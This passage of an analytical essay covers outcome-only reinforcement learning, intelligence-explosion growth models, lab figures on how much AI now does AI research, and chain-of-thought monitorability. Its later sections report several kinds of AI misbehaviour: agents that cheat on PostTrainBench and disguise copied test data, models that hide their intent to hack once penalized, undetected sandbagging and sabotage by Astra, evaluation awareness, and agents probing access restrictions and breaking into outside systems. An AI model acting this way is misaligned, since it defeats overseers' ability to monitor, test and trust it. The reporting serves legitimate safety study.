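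Chan and colleagues cite some direct evidence of research judgement in AI systems. In some situations, the systems predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would succeed and which next steps were worth taking. Developers can check such predictions against experiments that have already been run, so they can train this part of judgement with outcome rewards. But picking the best idea from a list is easier than coming up with a new question. The evidence also doesn't establish that the systems acquired their judgement through outcome rewards, since they may have learned it from research papers in their training text.

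The premise that skill carries over to work that is hard to check is also difficult to test, because testing it requires checking that work. Researchers could pay experts to judge a small sample of research choices, or wait a year to see which ones worked. Either method could measure the skill long before the method was practical for training. Until such studies exist, the transfer from maths to general reasoning is weak evidence about research judgement, because the general reasoning tests also have known answers.

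### Whether each round speeds up the next

Suppose that AI could do all AI research. Progress would accelerate only if the additional research more than made up for the growing difficulty of the problems. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines a model of this balance that other researchers adapted from the economics of growth:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the computational efficiency of the AI systems, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is higher when ideas get harder to find more quickly. If AI does all the research, its labour equals the available computing power C multiplied by its efficiency A. Substituting C·A for L gives

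dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, growth is faster than exponential when λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 7.7 years. With the values swapped, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects real efficiency to become infinite. The formula is useful only if it describes part of the rise before some limit applies.

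This model starts from AI that can already do research as well as a person, so it assumes what the premises about checking and carry-over are meant to establish. Ord also points out that it describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, in which more copies of an equally able researcher become available but none becomes more intelligent. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because the systems could also work on their own intelligence.

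Chan and colleagues express the balance as "returns to research effort", r, which also has a threshold of 1. Progress fades below it and accelerates above it. They cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill, based on historical data from three subfields of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would progress ten times as fast as it does today within about a year and a half of full automation.

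The paper acknowledges the uncertainty in those estimates and the other obstacles. Computing power could decide whether software alone can produce an intelligence explosion, but the evidence on it is mixed. If the experiments needed to find improvements must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce one. If small experiments remain informative, it might. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a web summary of the paper, mentions the loop overcoming diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks but leaves out the dispute over computing power.

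Ord adds an obstacle that is hard to see in the usual equations. A feedback loop has a generation time, the time it takes to build an improved system and put it to work on the next one. If successive rounds take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, any number of rounds fits into one year, so growth in the model can increase without limit within that year. If every round takes 3 months, only eight fit into two years, however large the gain from each. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite at a particular date. Ord concludes that faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once the generation time could fall no further.

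Training runs for new models can currently take 3 months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. They suggest that companies could avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its base training. This stage can be short when answers are quick to check. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 8 days, but the same number of updates with 8-hour experiments would take 9.5 years. Slow checks therefore make each attempt more expensive and each round of the loop longer. Silver and Sutton expect a similar delay wherever AI has to learn from physical experience, and suggest that it may act as "a natural brake" on self-improvement.

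Chan and colleagues judge that AI does not yet contribute enough to research for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. Company staff see results that outsiders can't, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans, so the difference in opinion is hard to use as evidence for either side.

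### Three kinds of autonomy

In DeepSeek's phrase "more autonomous and adaptive models", "autonomous" can describe how a model was trained, how long it works unaided, or who directs the research. This ambiguity makes the inference from learning from outcomes to AI that develops AI seem more direct than it is.

| Sense of "autonomous" | Example | Premises it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Less human data in training | A model learns mathematics without worked solutions | Outcome rewards replace demonstrations. To do without human questions and answers too, the loop must keep improving without new human input |
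| Longer unaided work | An agent spends a day on an experiment that a person has chosen | If it learns this from outcomes, results of long tasks must be cheap enough to check |
| Control over the research | A system decides what to study and which results to pursue | If it learns this from outcomes, research results must be cheap enough to check, and skill must carry over to choices that are hard to check |

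A system can have any one of these three properties without the others: learning without human examples, working alone for long periods, and control over research. AlphaZero learned without human games, but it had no control over what DeepMind studied next. An agent could learn to work alone for days by copying records of human engineers. Control over research also depends on permission, which a company could give or withhold regardless of how good the system's judgement is.

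R1-Zero is direct evidence only for the first kind of autonomy. Its success makes longer unaided work more plausible, because DeepSeek and others now apply similar training to agents that write and run code. It is much weaker evidence that AI could control research, where rewards take longer to arrive and there is little evidence that the training carries over.

None of the three kinds of autonomy guarantees that progress will accelerate, because acceleration depends on the premise about speed. But the amount of control people keep affects how fast research can go. Suppose choosing questions and approving results take 10% of a research project's time, and AI reduces the other 90% to almost nothing. The project then runs at most ten times as fast, because the human decisions take as long as before. To go faster, a company would have to make those decisions more quickly or hand some of them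 to the AI.

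## Measuring how much AI development AI systems now do

If people keep the slow decisions and AI does everything else, the speed of AI research depends on how much of the work that is. AI companies have begun to publish figures on this, which differ mainly because they measure different things. One figure is that AI leads about a quarter of a company's research work, and another is that staff feel twelve times as productive.

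The same questions apply to every figure. Which tasks does it cover, and are they the ones that are easy to check? Who decided whether the AI had succeeded? How often did a person step in? Did the company's models improve faster as a result, or did a slower step in the process hold up the work?

### Agents that train other models

Post-training turns a base model into a useful assistant, and R1-Zero's reinforcement learning was one form of it. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave this job to AI agents. Each agent has ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip to raise a small base model's score on a test. It can use the web but gets no code, training data or settings to start from. It may not train on the test's questions or submit a different model. Pairing each of four base models with each of seven tests gives 28 tasks.

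In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B at HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The base model solved none of 20 trial problems. The agent found training examples online, filtered out those that resembled the test, and started training on 203,178 of them. The job hit a time limit after almost six hours, with 38% done. The agent then cut the set to 20,000 examples, found a missing configuration file and reached a score of 28.7%. A last round of training raised the score to 37.3%. The fees for using Claude came to $4.62.

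The best agent in the original study used Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives its average results over the four base models.

| Test | Base model, standard prompt | Base model, worked examples in the prompt | After training by Opus 4.6 | Developers' official model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| ArenaHard-Writing (creative writing) | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
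| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| HealthBench-Easy (medical conversations) | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

Rank and colleagues weight each test by 1 / (official score − base score), so the weighted average reflects how much of the gap between the base and official scores an agent closes on a typical test. For Opus 4.6, that share is (23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5), or 36%.

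About two thirds of that gain needed no training, because a few worked examples in the prompt bring the average to 18.1%. The rest comes entirely from BFCL. On the other six tests taken together, the trained models did slightly worse than the untrained ones with examples. Even the gain on GPQA only brings the models up to 25%, the score expected from random guessing. The base models scored lower because they often failed to answer in the required form. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% overall fairly easily just by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. BFCL suits this kind of training especially well because its task is to produce a function call in exactly the right form.

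Agents sometimes beat professional engineers on individual tests. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model, trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, while Google's official version scores 67%. But the agent only had to improve function calling, while Google was training a general assistant.

The agents mostly used a conventional method, training models on example answers, and spent their effort on data and settings. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning. They followed a published recipe, first training on examples and then using GRPO with a simple answer check as the reward, which is the order DeepSeek used for R1. Sonnet 4.6 did this in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%.

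The agents also cheated. A language model audited the runs and raised 23 flags for training on test material, across five agents. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Another agent, running on the Chinese company MiniMax's M2.5, loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training and submitted the official model as its own work. Any run caught cheating gets the base model's score, so cheating inflates the results only when the auditor misses it. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the auditor can miss cheating and can also flag runs that didn't cheat.

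The scores have since risen a good deal. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a November paper on a new method for such agents, reports results for several base models. With Qwen3-4B, GPT-5.6 Sol raised the average score from 4.5% to 36.5%, and Opus 4.8 reached 30.8%. The official version scores 44.8%, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap from the base model. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 36% for Opus 4.6, which averages four base models, but they are higher than formatting alone should achieve. GPT-5.6 Sol's version beat the official one on BFCL, 93.5% to 84.0%, and came fairly close on GSM8K, but scored 13.6% against 49.2% in creative writing.

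Most of the questions above have clear answers for PostTrainBench. The tasks are public, no person helps during the run, and a fixed test scores the results. The benchmark does not test the choice of what to improve, because the agent is given its target at the start, and it does not measure whether progress is speeding up.

### MiniMax's "self-evolution"

In March 2026 MiniMax released M2.7 and called it the company's "first model deeply participating in its own evolution". The announcement, *Early Echoes of Self-Evolution*, describes two different activities.

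MiniMax says that its model M2.7 can handle 30% to 50% of the everyday workflow in its reinforcement-learning team. A researcher discusses an idea for an experiment with an agent running on M2.7. The agent then reviews the literature, prepares data, launches the experiment, reads the logs, fixes bugs and proposes changes to the code. People rejoin for discussion and "critical decisions". CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026) reports the 30% to 50% as a share of the workload in "certain research and development scenarios", which sounds broader than one team's routine.

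MiniMax doesn't define the percentage. If it is a share of working time, and AI cuts that time to zero, the team would finish its experiments 1.4 to 2 times as fast. If it is a share of the steps, the gain could be much smaller, because the remaining steps may be the slow ones.

In the other activity, which ran without people, MiniMax had M2.7 improve a model's programming results by changing its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and memory. In each of more than 100 rounds, M2.7 studied failures, planned a change, edited the scaffold's code, ran an evaluation and decided whether to keep the change. It searched for better sampling settings, wrote more specific working instructions and added a check for endless loops. MiniMax reports a 30% improvement on its internal evaluations.

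MiniMax's self-evolution is nearly the opposite of DeepSeek's. R1-Zero's parameters changed while people controlled everything around them. MiniMax's model changed its surroundings, and none of the changes that MiniMax lists were to the model's parameters. MiniMax chose the goal and set up the loop.

The 30% improvement may also be partly luck, because a loop that keeps whatever scores best will keep some lucky results. Suppose that a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 200 tasks, and that 100 changes to its scaffold have no effect. The best of the 100 results would still be about 59% on average, an apparent relative improvement of 18%. Testing on tasks that weren't used for selection would reveal the problem, but MiniMax reports no such test for this experiment. It does report that M2.7 won medals in two thirds of 22 machine-learning competitions, averaged over three trials. This is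 respectable outside evidence of engineering skill, although the models M2.7 built there were not its own successors.

### The companies' own measures

Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring it requires direct evidence from inside AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both published such evidence in September.

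Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research AI does, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic measures the first on a scale from the research organization Epoch AI, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

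By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. When Claude "leads" work in this sense, someone else writes the prompt and oversees the work, so the 26% figure doesn't mean that Claude directs a quarter of the company's research.

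Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other work records, and its own models did the rating. If the models overrated AI's contribution, the level would be too high, but that bias alone could hardly produce a rise from under 1% to 26% if their standards stayed the same. The records might also have changed as agents began to document more of their work. The direction of the change is therefore more trustworthy than the exact number.

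AI's share of the work can also rise without people doing any less. Suppose a team used to complete 100 tasks a month, all by hand, and its agents now complete 35 more that nobody would have bothered with before. AI then leads 26% of the work. The original 100 tasks still take as long as before, so whether the models improve faster depends on the value of the extra 35.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

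Much of the supporting evidence concerns usage. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent computation a day. In total, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Running time measures input, so a day an agent spends on a failed approach counts as much as a day spent on a successful one.

OpenAI also measured how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. An AI classifier graded tasks where it could find a definite outcome, and sorted them by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range involved at least one human intervention, and OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks get more complex. OpenAI's definition of an intern includes handling tasks that take several days. Agents can presumably complete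 some of those, but probably with a lot of help.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. Every type grew between January and August, including technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of the output. This may be because skill at checkable work carries over slowly to choosing what to study, or because researchers prefer to do the planning themselves.

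OpenAI acknowledges the limits of its numbers. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than ever before, but the company also had more computing power. It expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of people's time. Anthropic has met the same problem, as human code review has already become the bottleneck there, according to The Decoder.

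### Open-ended research and staff estimates

Outside tests of complete research projects are rare. In one, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents handled all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two projects is a small sample, and people who have worked on a question for months may judge someone else's answer harshly. Still, the combination of competent engineering and unconvincing research is consistent with OpenAI's own data on planning.

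People also disagree about what the published charts show. OpenAI describes success on its researchers' tasks as generally rising, but in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

Companies often ask staff how much faster AI makes them, but the answers are hard to use. In a 2025 trial by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools. The programmers believed that the tools had sped them up (Bowley 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). METR then tried to repeat the trial with newer tools but couldn't get reliable results, partly because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they couldn't serve as a control group. The 19% figure is out of date as an estimate of AI's effect on programmers, but the trial is still good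 evidence that people can misjudge even the direction of that effect.

METR (2026) raised the same concern in May when it reviewed Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a risk report. It recommended a larger sample and more finely graded answers, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing reply as a "no". It also objected that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it automates all of it.

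The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by autumn, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model felt on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast.

Both numbers could be right. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged, all the work together takes half as long. Employees thinking mainly of the tasks they hand to AI would then report a twelvefold gain, even though the company as a whole was moving only twice as fast. The polls don't show whether employees answered this way.

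### Whether progress has sped up

The best and newest evidence on overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. Most of the estimates rely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number.

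| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent growth look steeper than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling, while the second would have little effect on it.

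Anthropic's own statements had been slightly more cautious. In a public document in August, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that the factor exceeded two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In September, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks, and reported no sustained doubling. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. These are different interpretations of similar evidence, on either side of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from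 the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Unreleased models account for part of the change since the spring. Todd warned then, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Claude Mythos's jump might be a fluke because it was a single data point. Anthropic has since trained several more unreleased models, and thezvi notes that including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The additional data points make a fluke look less likely, but nobody outside Anthropic can test them.

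METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and that guess is right, then without AI's help the models would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic told METR that AI helps mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions still play a smaller role.

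Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the reply of Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but says that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He also says that it is hard to quantify exactly how much AI helps, and promises a report with the company's own analysis.

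Even a well-established doubling would not show that the process is self-reinforcing. AI assistance could double the speed of research once, after which progress would continue at the new speed without accelerating further. Comparing the years before October 2025 with the year after can detect a change of pace, but not whether it is a one-time increase or the start of continued acceleration. In September, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves, and METR's estimate is consistent with that.

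Thezvi draws a much more alarming conclusion, that full recursive self-improvement is less than a year away on a naive extrapolation and that there is no clear bottleneck. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck likely to prevent further progress in the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current one. Its finding is too uncertain to support a date, though it does remove one reason to assume that progress will soon slow.

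### Why reinforcement learning can't take all the credit

The training method behind R1-Zero may have produced much of the speed-up, since companies now train their agents partly on outcomes and METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, the kind a verifier can score. But the published figures don't isolate the method's effect, because they compare whole systems that differ in several ways at once.

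The scaffold alone can make a large difference to an agent's score. In PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% with OpenAI's own agent software and 7.7% with OpenCode, an open-source alternative, barely above the untrained models' 7.5%. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several projects that raised PostTrainBench scores by reorganizing the agent's work. DataMaster records its attempts to find good training data and reuses what it learned, and AutoTrainess turns planning, data preparation, training and evaluation into explicit steps. M2.7's 30% gain also came from the scaffold and sampling settings.

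Base training and the supply of worked examples for models to copy have also changed between generations of models. METR saw separate figures for improvements in base training and in reinforcement learning, but those figures are not public. Reinforcement learning is also only one part of DeepSeek's current training process.

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* builds many post-training tasks that a computer can run, so that a model can learn from recorded attempts how to train other models. This may eventually bring the self-evolution of reasoning closer to autonomous AI development, because it would make part of AI research an ordinary training task. People would still define what counts as a better model.

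A company could measure reinforcement learning's contribution by running its model from before and after that stage on PostTrainBench, with the same scaffold. At the prices Rank and colleagues quote, running all 28 tasks costs up to about $840 in chip time and up to about $910 in model fees. Any of the large companies could afford to run this comparison many times.

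## How outcome-only rewards affect oversight

As agents do more of the work of AI development, the people responsible for them need ways to notice when an agent cheats or exceeds its instructions. They can read its chain of thought, usually with the help of a second model, and they can test its behavior before relying on it. Training on outcomes may weaken both methods. An outcome reward gives the same score to a correct solution written in plain English and one written in fragments nobody can follow. It also gives the same score to a program that solves the problem and one that passes by exploiting a flaw in the tests.

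An outcome-only reward does not favour unreadable reasoning. The text can stay readable for as long as the base model's habits last, but the reward does nothing to preserve them. The reward does favour cheating when an unintended method succeeds more often than the intended one, and training then makes that method more common.

Because outcome-only rewards don't depend on how a model's reasoning looks, they give the model no incentive to make that reasoning look innocent, which is one advantage for oversight.

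### Mixed languages in R1-Zero's reasoning

Guo and colleagues attribute R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese within a chain of thought to the base model, which was trained on text in several languages, mainly those two. The reward did nothing to discourage the switching.

For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, which is the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the intended language:

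R = (words in the intended language) / (all words)

A 1,000-word chain of thought with 900 English words earns a language reward of 0.9 on an English question. Even small differences in this reward can have a large effect under GRPO. Suppose all 16 attempts at a question are correct, but eight are entirely in English and eight are only 80% in English. Every advantage would be zero without the language reward. Adding it makes the scores differ by 0.2, which becomes advantages of +1 and −1 after dividing by the standard deviation. Training then pushes towards English as strongly as it would push towards correct answers if half the attempts had failed.

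DeepSeek tested the reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The consistency of the model's language declined steadily during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same in both runs, but coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. Guo and colleagues accepted the lower coding scores because people prefer text they can read.

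This is good evidence that outcome training can erode readability and that a simple reward can protect it. The small drop in coding performance may mean that mixing languages was slightly useful to the model, or only that the second objective interfered with the first. But the reward only counts words, so a chain of thought in perfect English can still omit that the model is cheating.

### Why OpenAI keeps graders away from the reasoning

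OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes why it is valuable to read a model's reasoning. Models that cheated on coding tasks often wrote that they intended to, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack", and a second language model could catch them by reading their reasoning. People could hardly catch them by checking the output, since nobody can realistically review 10,000 lines of code written by a better programmer. When OpenAI penalized the incriminating thoughts, most of the misbehaviour continued and the model learned to hide its intent.

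Suppose, for example, that a model makes 16 attempts at a coding task with flawed tests. In four attempts it exploits the flaw and says so, in four it exploits the flaw without saying so, and in eight it tries to solve the problem properly and fails. The table gives the GRPO advantages under three rewards.

| Attempts | Reward for passing the tests | Same, but no credit if the reasoning mentions cheating | Same, but cheating scores worse than failing |
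|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cheat and say so | +1.00 | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| 4 cheat silently | +1.00 | +1.73 | −1.00 |
| 8 fail honestly | −1.00 | −0.58 | +1.00 |

The plain outcome reward teaches the model to cheat, but not to stop mentioning the cheating in its reasoning. Grading the reasoning makes cheating without mentioning it the most rewarded behaviour. Only the last reward discourages cheating itself, and it requires a grader that can recognize cheating from the model's actions.

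OpenAI therefore has a policy against grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but has sometimes broken it by accident. Its report *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* discloses that graders saw the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but it can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agrees with that analysis. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes Anthropic for similar accidents.

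DeepSeek's language reward also grades the chain of thought, so it would break a strict version of OpenAI's rule. The risk is probably smaller, because counting English words does not directly reward a model for concealing a plan. To make reasoning presentable, OpenAI suggests leaving the original text alone and having a separate model summarize it for users.

### Whether outcome training makes reasoning harder to monitor

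The evidence from before Astra is more reassuring than the argument about indifference suggests. A March 2026 study by researchers at OpenAI and three universities measured "controllability", a model's ability to shape its chain of thought on request. In a typical task, the model must answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most of the models succeeded less than 10% of the time, and that DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 0.1% of cases. When told to avoid the word "XOR", GPT-5.2 Thinking used it, detected the mistake, and then used it four more times.

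Low controllability helps oversight, because a model that can't follow instructions about its reasoning will probably also struggle to disguise that reasoning. Training with verifiable rewards reduced controllability more than tenfold, probably because such training doesn't reward obeying arbitrary rules about wording. This kind of training also made R1-Zero worse at following instructions.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, examined the question more directly by tracking two of the company's large training runs. On average, reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce monitorability, but it did in some cases. On science questions with a hint that gave away the answer, the chain of thought got shorter during training and the monitor caught less. A shorter chain of thought leaves less to read, so rewards that penalize every reasoning token, as DeepSeek's now do, might have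 the same effect.

The evidence from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is less encouraging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that take little reasoning.

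OpenAI says that these findings come largely from tests in which it pushed the model to hide. But the system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, also reports a decrease for Astra on the company's standard evaluations, and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the word "substantial". Forkast, a trade news site, puts controllability at 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol. Those figures may not be comparable with the 0.3% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which applied only to reasoning 10,000 characters long.

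Outcome rewards do not obviously explain this reversal, because reinforcement learning had made earlier models worse at controlling their reasoning. Something else about Astra probably changed, and it may have been the architecture. Astra is a looped Transformer, which can pass its internal state through the same layers several times before producing the next token, so it can do more computation without writing it out. It is uncertain, though, whether this design made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they were alarmed mainly because other companies might copy the technique and take it further, not necessarily because of its effect on Astra. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, complained of "confused reporting" on the subject, according to TNW (2026).

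To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to measure monitorability in an ordinary model and a looped one, before and after reinforcement learning. If monitorability was lower only in the looped model, and was already lower before reinforcement learning, the reward could not have caused the difference.

### Models that recognize a test

The other way to oversee a model is to test it, which works only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. Researchers call signs that a model recognizes an evaluation "evaluation awareness." In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run.

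Training on outcomes could plausibly lead a model to think about how it is scored. A verifier checks the answer to every training question, and a model that works out what the verifier accepts may earn more reward. GRPO would then reinforce the thoughts about scoring that appear in high-reward responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls such reasoning "metagaming" when the model writes about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. If the model also acts on these thoughts in a way that undermines what the test is meant to measure, OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming".

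A single run can show that awareness rose during training, but not why. The model also became more capable, and a more capable model may be better at noticing artificial situations. A second run on the same questions with different rewards would help separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of greater capability.

The effect of test awareness on results depends on how the model responds to it. Suppose a model misbehaves on 2% of tasks, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 20.6% of tests, the measured rate is 1.6%, which is not very misleading. If it recognizes 90%, the measured rate is 0.2%, a tenth of the real one. The published percentages count only awareness that a model puts into words, so they are likely to be too low, especially for models that disclose less of their thinking.

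OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra take the final turn with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. The simulation may have made the test recognizable. When OpenAI asked another model to pick the genuine record from pairs of genuine and simulated ones, it chose Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time. Random guessing would have produced 50%.

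### Exploitable rewards and wider misbehaviour

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

That is roughly what you would expect from models that have learned to seek high scores by any route that works. But it is weak evidence about the cause, because nobody has run the same evaluation on agents trained differently. The problems were also unusually hard, so the agents may have looked for other routes because the intended one kept failing.

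Controlled experiments are more informative. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that they had taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the coding tasks. For instance, it cooperated with malicious users and attempted sabotage when working as a coding agent. When the researchers prevented the cheating, the wider misbehaviour didn't develop.

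Telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable also prevented most of the damage, without fixing the reward. The model still learned to exploit the tests, but the habit no longer spread to other kinds of misbehaviour. What a model learns from a reward therefore seems to depend partly on whether the rewarded act broke a rule. Ordinary safety training on conversations was less successful, because the model then behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved as an agent.

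These results suggest that the problem lies in outcome rewards that a model can exploit, rather than in outcome rewards in general. The researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks that allowed it, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal training. It does mean that the quality of the verifier matters for safety as well as for how much a model learns.

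OpenAI's results for Astra support the view that better rewards can help. During Astra's training, OpenAI penalized cheating and unauthorized actions wherever they arose. It later gave the model some of the hardest problems from the benchmark that had led to the Hugging Face incident. It also planted easier targets outside the assigned task to see whether the model would attack them. OpenAI says it had not built training tasks to resemble this test.

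| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a refusal from an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in the replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

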